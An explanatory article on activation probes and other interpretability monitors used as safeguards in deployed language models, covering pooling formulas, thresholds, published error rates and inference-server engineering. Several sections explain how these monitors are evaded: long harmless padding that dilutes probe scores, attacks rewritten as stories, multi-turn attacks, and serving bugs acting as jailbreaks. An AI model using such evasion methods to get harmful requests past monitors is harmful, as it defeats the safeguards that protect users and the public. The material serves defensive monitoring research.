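# Interpretability features built into AI systems as safeguards: how they work and whether they make deployed systems more robust

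## What it means to build interpretability into an AI system

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand the inner workings of an AI system, including why it produced a particular output. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the word in its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety* both for working out how machine learning systems reach their decisions and for designing systems whose decisions are easy to follow. A built-in interpretability feature is an example of the second. It is a part of an AI system, planned at design time, that exposes some of the system's inner workings to a person or a program while the system runs.

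Large language models need such features because their behavior comes from training rather than from rules written by engineers. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it gives one answer rather than another. Developers have begun to use built-in features as safeguards, for instance to block a request for help with a cyberattack before the model answers it. They hope that making a system's internal workings partly readable will also make it more robust in use. Whether it does depends on where the feature is in the system, what it reports and how one measures robustness.

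### One request on its way through a model

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to find out why a web server is refusing connections and fix it. Software splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through the model's layers, a series of processing steps that often number several dozen. At each layer, the model computes a new list for every token, drawing on the tokens before it. Each of these lists, called an activation, may contain thousands of numbers, and a person can't tell what they mean by looking at them.

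The model uses the output of its last layer to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Many models first write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, and then produce an answer or a tool call, which is an instruction that other software carries out, such as restarting a server. A log records the exchange.

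| Point on the path | What exists there | What can sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's text and any attached documents | Text filter (reads nothing internal) |
| Activations | Lists of numbers, per token and per layer | Probe; sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of labelled directions; steering, which edits it |
| A specially designed layer | Variables with human-readable names | Concept bottleneck |
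| Written reasoning | Text produced before the answer | Chain-of-thought monitor |
| Output or tool call | The answer, or an action about to happen | Text filter or human approval (reads nothing internal) |
| Log | The exchange and any monitor readings | Stored readings for later investigation |

How early a safeguard can act depends on which part of the exchange it monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes at Google DeepMind that read only the user's prompt, so they can flag it before the model starts to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a probe at Anthropic that runs throughout the model's reply, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

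A reading has no effect until someone connects it to a response. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists the usual responses: logging the case, filtering or changing the content, flagging unusual activity, shutting the system down, or triggering a failsafe.

### A score, a threshold and two kinds of error

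A probe is a small classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, and it takes activations as input. Suppose a token's activation has just three entries, (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and training has set the probe's weights to (1.0, 0.5, 1.5). Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives the token's score, 0.5 − 0.5 + 3.0 = 3.0. If the four tokens of a short request score 3.0, 1.0, 2.0 and 2.0, their mean is 2.0. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts this mean to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor flags any request that scores above the operator's threshold, so with a threshold of 0.8 it flags this one.

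Suppose the monitor receives 10,010 requests, ten of them harmful. It flags eight of the ten, along with 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Its false negative rate, the share of harmful cases that it misses, is 20%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 1%. Even at that low rate, only 8 of the 108 flags are correct, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 without changing the probe might cut the false alarms to 10 and the correct flags to 5, which would lower the false positive rate to 0.1% but raise the false negative rate to 50%.

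Setting a threshold therefore requires judging which errors are worse. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error, giving a weight of 50 to a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 to a missed attack, and 2 to a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack.

### Built into the model, or into the system around it

Researchers draw the line between built-in and added interpretability in different places. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish post-hoc analysis, which applies external tools to a finished model, from intrinsic interpretability, which makes the model's own computation readable. They count a method as intrinsic if the model computes its output through the readable parts, so that changing those parts changes the output. A concept bottleneck meets this test because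 it makes the prediction pass through named variables. A probe fails because deleting it leaves the model's computation unchanged. They therefore class probes as post-hoc analysis, and object that probes find correlations without establishing that the model uses the information.

A probe can be a planned part of a deployed system without being part of the model, because the system also includes the serving software, the monitors, the thresholds and the people who respond to flags. Before launch, engineers have to make the activations available, choose the layers, train the classifier and connect the threshold to a response. By contrast, if an analyst uses LIME or SHAP a week after an accident to vary the input and see how the output changes, the resulting explanation is part of neither the model nor the system. A sparse autoencoder is an analysis tool when used in a research laboratory, but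 it becomes a built-in feature if a product runs it on live requests.

The causal test still affects how much a reading is worth. A named variable on the computation path can tell an engineer something about what drove the output, an assurance that a probe's reading doesn't give. This holds only if no side channel carries information around the variable, and some hybrid designs add such a channel to recover accuracy.

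### Detecting a property without explaining it

A probe detects a property without explaining a decision. In the example, an operator can learn from the score of 0.88 that the request resembles the harmful cases in the probe's training data, but not which words raised the score or whether the resemblance is superficial.

Making a monitor readable can make it less accurate. *GateWatch* (2026) presents monitors that a person can read because they are Boolean circuits, which are rules made of logical operations such as AND and OR. One complete monitor of this kind reached 95.49% accuracy, compared with 89.44% for a probe that used sparse autoencoder features. The best probe on raw activations was more accurate than both, but it had no readable rule.

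Xueping Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a model computes its activations from its input by a fixed procedure, so they hold no information that the full input lacks. A successful probe therefore does not reveal a hidden intention, and a reader of the input with unlimited resources could do at least as well as any probe. Probes are useful in practice because a property can be detected more easily or with less computation in the activations than in the text.

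The explanation a system needs to provide depends on who will use it. Rhys Ward argues in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance on safety-critical systems from the University of York, that developers mainly need global explanations, which cover a model's overall logic and help them predict where it will fail. End users and accident investigators need local explanations, which cover a single decision. An automatic block can rely on detection alone, but a user who contests it will want a reason.

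### The parts of operational robustness

Bengio and colleagues define robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including under deliberate attack. For a system in daily use, the term also has to cover changing traffic, software updates, and how quickly operators find and repair faults. Assessing this operational robustness means measuring misses, false alarms, behaviour under distribution shift, resistance to attack, time to find a fault, and cost. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed none of the attacks placed in very long prompts, but it flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts.

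Miss and false alarm rates are meaningful only with a stated threshold and unit, such as a single step or a whole task. Researchers often report AUROC instead, which involves no threshold. It is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. In Xueping Gao's test with AI agents that had read planted instructions, a probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases containing an unsafe attempt when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms. Gao had required 40 such cases and labels the sample insufficient. The unit matters because a monitor may check many steps in one task. With a 5% false alarm rate per step and ten independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%.

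Distribution shift is a difference between the data a monitor learned from and the data it meets in use. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe that averages token scores on short prompts, and it missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of attacks in very long prompts filled with computer code. The earlier example shows how this can happen. Adding 96 harmless tokens, each with a score of −1.0, to the four suspicious ones lowers the mean from 2.0 to −0.88 and the final score from 0.88 to 0.29, so the monitor lets the request through even though it is as harmful as before.

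Operators can also cause shift themselves. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary updates to a model change a probe's false positive rate at a fixed threshold, while AUROC hardly changes. Some changes are nearly harmless. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), varying the batch size and numerical precision of the serving software changed only 0.076% of probe verdicts on prompts.

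Attacks differ from distribution shift because someone is searching for the monitor's weak spots. Cunningham and colleagues measured high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, counting attacks that extracted substantially detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The rate fell from 0.01871 for an older system without probes to 0.00505 for the newest one, which combines a probe with a separate text classifier. Kramár and colleagues reported less encouraging results for probes used alone. When another model rewrote attacks as innocent-looking stories, their selected probe missed 42.46% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same text and a detection prompt, missed 20.65%.

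Researchers who build monitors give less attention to how long faults take to find, although this directly affects operators. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) studied silent failures in a continuously running language-model agent system, meaning failures whose error signal never reached a person in usable form. People reading the product as users found about 70% of these failures, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. Failures in which the system turned an internal error into fluent, plausible text took between 13 hours and 60 days to detect. The system has no interpretability feature and is a single installation run by Wu, but the figures give some idea of the delay that a readout of internal state would have to shorten.

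Safeguards can require more computing, delay responses, need human review and annoy users whom the system wrongly refuses. Probes require less computing because they use activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model that reads the same text.

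### Four grades of evidence

Most published figures come from tests on stored data, in which researchers run the monitor over a fixed collection of cases with known labels. These tests are easy to run and repeat, and they give exact error rates, but they cannot include attacks that nobody has invented yet. Tests on archived traffic from real users also belong in this category. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's first system of this family, reports 0.38% more refusals on 5,000 past conversations from Claude.ai.

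In red-teaming, people try to defeat the system, often for a reward. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system of Cunningham and colleagues, making roughly 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk vulnerability. The result depends on who attacks. In an earlier version without a probe, participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak (a prompting strategy that works across all the target questions), but expert attackers outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

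In a shadow deployment, the safeguard runs on live traffic and records its decisions without enforcing them. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Without knowing which live requests were harmful, nobody can convert this flag rate into a false positive rate, and it doesn't measure how many harmful requests the system missed. Attackers also have no refusals to learn from. The paper compares the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which came from stored conversations. It also compares production refusal rates and gives 0.073% for the last-generation system, so the improvement is real but much smaller.

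Measurements of how a safeguard performs in enforced use are the hardest evidence to obtain. Wu first ran a monitor, which reads the agent system's output text, in a shadow phase, where the first run exposed a systematic false alarm. Wu then switched the monitor to enforcement, and it raised no alarms in 12 observed days. Wu therefore reports its precision, the share of alarms that are right, as undefined and declines to count the absence of alarms as success. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed probes now used in user-facing versions of Gemini, but the error rates in their main comparison come from stored test sets. A company's decision to deploy a safeguard is evidence that the company finds it affordable and tolerable, but only weak evidence that it prevents harm.

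### Internal monitors among other safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report* lists monitors of internal computation among the tools for controlling AI systems during deployment, along with hardware checks, monitoring of user behaviour, content filters, chain-of-thought monitors, human approval and sandboxing, which prevents an agent from acting directly on the outside world. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing and remain vulnerable to some attacks. They say internal monitors can be an efficient way to detect deception, but current methods "lack robustness and reliability".

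The same review also lists interpretability among methods for verifying that a model is safe, and says these methods had seen little use in production systems. The review dates from February 2026, a month after Google DeepMind described its Gemini probes. The two accounts are consistent because one concerns explanation and the other detection. Probes that flag requests had reached a product, but according to the review, tools that would let a person inspect a model and vouch for it were still mostly confined to research.

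Because single safeguards fail, Bengio and colleagues point to defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection. Layers help only to the extent that they fail on different cases, and a test on stored data favours internal monitors on this point. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on jailbreak attempts from human red-teaming and found that an internal probe agreed less closely with an external text classifier than two external classifiers agreed with each other. The probe and the classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

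## Probes that read a model's activations

A probe and a text classifier probably make different mistakes because the probe reads activations and the classifier reads words. To build a probe, engineers collect labelled conversations, record the model's activations on them, fit a formula that scores each token, combine the token scores into one score for the whole text, and set a threshold. Whether a probe works on long prompts depends largely on pooling, the step that combines the token scores.

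### From labelled conversations to token scores

The labels on the training examples determine what a probe detects. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, using 3,175 examples: 1,928 short requests for help with cyberattacks, 1,206 harmless prompts, and 41 conversations that become malicious over several turns. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack requests. A year earlier, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had trained on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons. Claude models wrote all of these prompts, and the training set also included versions in other languages, in ciphers and inside known jailbreak templates.

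Engineers then run each conversation through the model and record the activations. A probe can read one layer, which gives it a single list of numbers per token, or all layers, whose lists are joined end to end. Reading all layers gives the probe more information and many more weights to fit. Kramár and colleagues used one layer, halfway through the model, saved its activations to disk and reused them for each new probe design. For the all-layer probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues found that moving so much data took longer than running the model again, so they recomputed the activations during training.

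A linear probe gives token j the score

sⱼ = w·xⱼ + b

where w·xⱼ is the weighted sum from the earlier example, with weights w and activation xⱼ, and b is a constant that shifts every score. Training looks for values of w and b that separate the two classes. The procedure pools the token scores, converts the result to a probability with the sigmoid function, and computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the probe gives a harmful conversation a probability of 0.88, the loss is 0.13. If it gives 0.29, the loss is 1.24. Each training step changes the weights slightly to reduce the average loss. Kramár and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps, each over the full training set.

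Many probes first pass each activation through a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and score its output yⱼ instead of xⱼ. This lets the probe respond to combinations of entries that a weighted sum can't capture. The MLP in the Gemini study has two layers of 100 units.

### Pooling token scores into one score

The simplest rule uses only the last token, on the assumption that its activations contain what matters about the text. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typing errors, combined as a stress test, lowered the detection rate of such a probe by 12.0 percentage points at a 1% false positive rate, and that resetting the threshold did not restore it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to make the last position more informative by adding a question to the prompt about whether it contained harmful biological information. Processing the added text takes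 extra computation that most probes do not need.

A mean-pooled linear probe uses every token equally:

F = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, F is the score for the whole text, and the constant b is added at the end. Because the formula is linear, scoring the average activation gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that scoring the tokens first lets researchers display the scores as a heatmap over the text. An engineer investigating a false alarm can then see which tokens raised the score, though not why the model represents them as it does.

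The exponential moving average, or EMA, gives more weight to recent tokens:

Eⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·Eⱼ₋₁, with E₀ = 0, and F = maxⱼ Eⱼ

With α = 0.5, the value used in both the Anthropic and the Google work, a token's influence halves with each token that follows. The final score is the highest value the average reaches anywhere in the text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced this rule because they saw mean pooling fail on long inputs. They trained the probe the same way as the mean probe and changed only the scoring. On a test set with unfamiliar jailbreaks, the mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, a language model needing about 0.6% of the main model's compute. The EMA probe did better than a classifier needing 2%, but worse than one needing 9%. Some of the test prompts came from attackers trying to defeat other classifiers, so the comparison doesn't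 measure how well the probe resists attacks designed against it.

An attention probe learns how much weight each token should get:

F = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

Each head h has two learned lists, a query qₕ that determines each token's weight and a value vₕ that determines the score the weight multiplies. The head divides the sum of these products by the sum of the weights, so its result is a weighted average of the token scores. Different heads can learn to detect different signs of harm, and the probe adds their results.

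MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues developed for long prompts, replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

F = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Each head takes its single highest-scoring token and ignores the rest of the text.

Their maximum of rolling means combines the two ideas. For every run of ten consecutive tokens, ending at token t, it computes an attention-weighted average:

Rₜ = Σⱼ aⱼ(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ, for j from t − 9 to t, with aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ), and F = maxₜ Rₜ

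The formula shows one head, but the standard version has ten. Other researchers use simpler forms of the same rule. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) describes a probe on the open model Qwen2.5-32B that takes plain averages over 16 tokens and keeps the highest.

### A short harmful passage in a long prompt

Suppose an attacker pastes a 20-token harmful request into 99,980 tokens of ordinary code. The probe classifies individual tokens well, scoring each harmful one +5 and each harmless one −1. The mean is (20 × 5 − 99,980) / 100,000, or −0.9988, which the sigmoid converts to 0.27. An entirely harmless prompt would have a mean of −1, so no practical threshold separates the two. The maximum of a plain 10-token rolling mean is +5, because at least one window lies inside the harmful passage, and the sigmoid converts this to 0.99. The EMA gets almost as high, reaching 2 after the first harmful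 token, 3.5 after the second and 4.6 after the fourth.

Learned attention weights reduce the dilution, but they may not remove it. If the query gives each harmful token a weight of e⁵, about 148, and each harmless token a weight of 1, then the 20 harmful tokens in a 200-token prompt have 94% of the total weight, and the pooled score is 4.66. In the 100,000-token prompt, the same 20 tokens have 2.9% of the weight, and the score is −0.83. An attention probe trained on short prompts doesn't need to learn larger differences in weight, because these are already enough to classify its training data.

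Taking a maximum causes the opposite problem. Suppose that one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, and that tokens behave independently. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has about a 1% chance of a false alarm. At 100,000 tokens the chance is 63%, and at 900,000 it is above 99.9%. Real tokens aren't independent, so the exact figures will differ, but the risk still grows with length.

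A window lowers this risk because several neighbouring tokens must score highly together. A lone harmless token with a score of +5, surrounded by tokens at −1, gives a plain maximum of 5, an EMA peak of 2 and a 10-token mean of only −0.4. The same averaging can hide harmful content. If the 20 harmful tokens were scattered at least ten tokens apart, no window would contain more than one of them, and the highest rolling mean would also be −0.4. A longer window is therefore less affected by isolated spikes but more likely to miss scattered evidence.

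### The test on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Kramár and colleagues included in their test the kinds of changes in input that a deployed probe would meet. They trained the probes on short prompts and short multi-turn conversations, and set thresholds on a validation set of only short attacks and short harmless prompts. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The harmless training prompts came from one Google product, and the harmless validation and test prompts came from another. None of the harmless validation prompts involved coding, while all of the harmless test prompts were coding requests.

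The final test covered nine kinds of data, four harmless and five harmful. It included ordinary prompts, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. For the harmless long prompts, the researchers surrounded coding requests with whole software repositories, which brought their average length above 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks similarly, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

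The paper compares classifiers by a weighted average of their nine error rates, Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ. The stated weights are the same as those for choosing thresholds, including 5 for a missed attack. The table below shows six of the nine error rates for some of the classifiers, with the published weighted error in the last column. All figures are percentages. The two Gemini models in the table receive the prompt as text, with an instruction to detect attacks.

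| Classifier | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Story attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 20.65 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.01 | 13.42 | 20.85 | 33.87 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 35.50 | 2.38 |
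| Rolling-means probe, scored with MultiMax | 0.5 | 1.85 | 8.12 | 1.73 | 22.01 | 22.97 | 2.50 |
| Rolling-means probe (selected) | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 47.56 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 14.15 | 8.63 |
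| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12 | 82.14 | 9.51 | 0.0 | 20.85 | 38.52 | 38.14 |

The results on long prompts closely match the expected effect of dilution. The attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks, nearly as many as the mean linear probe, although both had caught most short ones. The selected probe, which uses the maximum of rolling means, missed 3.03%. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts, although they write that attention probes raise too many alarms on long prompts. The probes that did raise too many were those that took a maximum over single tokens, especially MultiMax with 20 heads.

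The long-attack figures are based on fewer cases than the study's data tables suggest. The researchers started with 2,147 long attacks and removed 1,711 because the underlying requests also appeared in the training data, which left 436. Nearly all the published percentages fit a test set of only 231 prompts. In a set that size, the selected probe would have missed seven prompts and the mean probe 229. That difference is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the gap of about seven prompts between the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash is much less certain.

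Kramár and colleagues report a weighted error of 2.50% for the rolling-means probe with MultiMax scoring, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. The probe therefore beats only Flash Lite, although they write that it outperforms all the language-model classifiers. The error rates in their table reproduce these weighted errors only if a missed attack has a weight of 2. With the stated weight of 5, the error would be about 3.14% for Flash and 3.55% for the probe, so Flash would still come first. However, the researchers estimate that probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models.

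### Where the selected probe remains weak

The selected probe missed 42.46% of attacks rewritten as stories. It also missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, about twice the rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had no story attacks and only 41 multi-turn attacks. Prompt length has little to do with either weakness. A pooling rule can help a probe find a signal in the token scores, but it can't create one if the probe's weights don't respond to that kind of attack.

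Rewriting a harmful request as a story could make it harmless, and a monitor would then be right to let it pass. The researchers therefore used another model to check that Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as the answer that a version without safety training gave to the original request. They also let the attacking model learn from its failures over several turns, but repeating its first attempt worked better. A patient human adversary might find better attacks than the model did.

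The threshold also affects these miss rates. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected probe's false alarms on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.21%, but its misses rose to 69.61% on story attacks and 9.96% on long attacks.

### Better pooling or longer training data

Training an attention probe on long prompts also solves most of the dilution problem. In the Gemini study, a probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.38%, slightly below that of any probe trained only on shorter text, but training cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training processors' memory, so engineers had to build a system that moved data in and out during the run. The cost matters most while a team is still comparing designs, because the team has to pay it again for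 each one.

A probe's accuracy depends partly on its random starting weights, so comparing designs takes many training runs. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the run with the lowest validation error. Selecting runs this way lowered test error by 0.3 percentage points for the median design, while switching from the mean linear probe to the best design lowered it by about 3.9 points. Resampling the runs showed no reliable difference between the best designs. The probe they selected beat MultiMax scoring in 48% of comparisons, and they preferred it because its results varied less from run to run.

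Kramár and colleagues also automated the search for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and found MultiMax again early in the run. The final design, which uses both the highest and the lowest values across the text, missed 4.76% of long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.53%. The probe's weights were trained only on short data, but the search used some long prompts to decide which designs to keep. The design therefore benefited from long examples, although the researchers present the result as coming from short training data alone.

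Results on other tasks do not favor one pooling rule everywhere. When the researchers tested their probes on 12 public data sets with the open model Gemma 2 9B, using similar training and test data, the ordinary attention probe was among the best, with a median AUROC of about 0.975. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), however, reports that attention pooling did worse than a plain mean in monitors designed to transfer between models, partly because harmful examples were rare and the probe had little chance to learn which tokens to weight. Balancing the classes reduced the gap but did not close it.

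A pooling rule also has to suit how the token scores were learned. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes probes fitted to the last token of a text and then scored by the maximum over all relevant tokens. Scoring them this way was worse in all six cases tested and lowered AUROC by up to 0.10. Similarly, in the Gemini study, a probe trained with attention but scored with MultiMax flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts, compared with 7.76% for a probe trained for MultiMax scoring.

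*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) offers a partial explanation from a different task, detecting false statements that a model has made up. Taking the maximum of raw activations did worse than averaging them in nine of twelve settings. When an MLP processed each token first, the maximum did better in all twelve. In one setting with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the MLP raised the maximum's AUROC from 0.880 to 0.937 but hardly changed the mean's. The largest raw entries may come from unrelated tokens, so taking the maximum works better once the network has learned useful features. This supports using an MLP before MultiMax, though the experiments don't cover harmful requests or very long prompts.

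### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

The Gemini probes score a complete prompt, whereas a probe that monitors a reply has to score the unfinished text after each token to determine whether the model can continue. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes for this task in how they trained their linear probe.

They first smooth the scores with a sliding-window mean. At each position t the probe uses the average of the last M token scores:

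mₜ = (1/M)(sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋ₘ₊₁)

With M = 16, one token with an unusual activation can't trigger an alarm unless its neighbours also score highly. Performance improved up to about this length and then declined, as expected from the trade-off between isolated spikes and diluted passages. In use, the researchers replace the window with an exponential moving average, so they store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. They did not test training directly with the moving average.

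Attention probes can also run during a reply, although their formula seems to require all earlier tokens. Kramár and colleagues show that each head can update its average A when a new token arrives with value v:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + β(v − Aₙ)

Here β is the new token's share of all the attention weight so far. The system keeps two numbers per head, the average and the total attention weight so far, and can discard the activations. Total computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text.

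The other change by Cunningham and colleagues deals with the labels, which apply to whole exchanges. Two conversations might open with the same harmless chemistry question, but one goes on to instructions for a weapon and is labeled harmful, while the other stays harmless and is labeled that way. The shared opening therefore gets both labels. If every position counts equally in training, a probe would minimize its average loss by giving that opening a 0.5 probability of being harmful, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

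The softmax-weighted loss avoids this by counting positions according to their scores:

Loss = Σₜ cₜ·ℓ(y, σ(mₜ)), with cₜ = exp(mₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(mₖ/τ)

In this formula, ℓ is the ordinary loss at one position, y is the label of the exchange, σ is the sigmoid function, and k runs over all scored positions. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, from counting only the highest when τ is very low to counting all positions equally when it is very high. The researchers set τ to 1.

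If a harmful exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −4 and +4 at three positions, equal weights give an average loss of 2.68. Nearly all of that loss comes from the first two positions, which are harmless and correctly scored. Softmax weights put 99.9% of the weight on the last position and reduce the loss to 0.02, so training does little to change the low scores. If the exchange is harmless and the +4 is a mistake, softmax weights instead raise the loss from 1.35 to 4.02. This heavier penalty suits a monitor that can stop a reply, because one false alarm is enough to block everything that follows.

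Cunningham and colleagues tested these changes on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, setting each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Attacks succeeded most often against a probe with neither change, less often with either one, and least often with both. Using both also worked better than using a loss based on the highest score so far, which sends the training signal through only one token at a time.

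### Layers and cost

In the same test, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe that read all of the model's layers, and probes on fewer layers always did worse. The all-layer probe was more robust than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as robust as the larger, which the researchers made from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, a drawback that would not show up in the ordinary conversations used to set the threshold.

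This result doesn't show that an all-layer probe would solve the problems found at Google. Cunningham and colleagues cut their test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, far below the lengths at which the Gemini probes failed, and they used existing attacks, so nobody was searching for weaknesses in this particular probe. Kramár and colleagues list the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation of their work. No published test has yet compared both designs on the same long prompts and the same attacks.

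Reading every layer adds very little computation. A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation entry, or 2 × L × d operations per token for a model with L layers of width d. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, according to the configuration in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), a post on Google's developer blog, so a probe on it needs about 667,000 operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 377,000 is too low because it uses the wrong dimensions for this model, 46 layers and a width of 4,096.

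The separate classifier in the example is Gemma 3 4B. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists about 3.9 billion parameters for the part of this model that processes text. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the classifier needs about 7.8 billion operations per token, close to the original estimate of 8 billion. With the right dimensions, the probe needs about 12,000 times less arithmetic than the classifier, instead of about 21,000 times less.

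## From a monitor's score to a decision on live traffic

A linear probe needs so little arithmetic that computing its score hardly slows a model down. Accessing the activations is harder, because model-serving software is built to compute, use and discard them as fast as possible.

### Reading activations inside an inference server

An inference server is a program that runs a language model for many users at once. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the interpretability company modified the open-source server SGLang to record activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model that runs on eight graphics processors (GPUs).

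The server first reads the prompt, processing many tokens at once (prefill), then writes the reply one token at a time (decode). Several techniques that make the server fast also make activations harder to read. The server joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, so their activations arrive mixed together. It cuts long prompts into chunks, so a single prompt's activations arrive in several batches. It divides the work of each layer among the eight GPUs, so a reading at the wrong moment captures only part of an activation. It can also replay prerecorded sequences of GPU operations, which leave little room for an extra step that runs only on some requests.

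Goodfire's engineers read the activations at the end of a layer, after the GPUs have combined their partial results. The server quickly copies each activation to a reserved area of GPU memory and queues a short record of the copy's location and the tokens it covers. One background process then moves the copy to ordinary memory, and another sorts the activations by request and writes them to disk. The server continues processing the request during these slower transfers.

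With these changes, one machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. Ten such machines can record one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens in about six hours, compared with nearly a week for a simpler approach. The compressed recordings take up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. A live probe can avoid most of this data transfer by computing its score on the GPU and sending out only that number.

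Goodfire's figures are for throughput, the total number of tokens processed per second, not latency, the delay a user notices. The company recorded activations from existing text, so the server only had to do prefill. The engineers therefore left out support for prerecorded GPU operations, which save the most time in decode. A probe that monitors a reply has to run during decode, and leaving out those operations would probably slow every reply. Goodfire also built real-time steering of the model's reasoning on top of the same work, so live access to activations is possible at this scale, but the company doesn't report how much delay it adds.

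Sorting activations by request matters even more in a live system than in a recording. If the server attaches a score to the wrong request, it may block one user's harmless question and let another user's harmful one through. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks even when the classifier works correctly. They recommend testing the system end to end.

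### What a flag can set off

When a request scores above a threshold, the operator can log it, escalate it to a slower and more accurate monitor, or block it. A mistaken log entry takes up some storage and perhaps a few minutes of a reviewer's time. A mistaken escalation uses extra computing, and a mistaken block leaves a user's legitimate question unanswered. An operator can therefore set a low threshold for escalation and a much higher one for blocking.

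Escalation also causes most of the delay. If the second monitor takes 0.4 seconds and the server holds back the reply until it finishes, escalating 5.5% of requests adds only 0.022 seconds on average. However, this average hides the delay that some users notice, because about one request in 18 takes the full 0.4 seconds longer.

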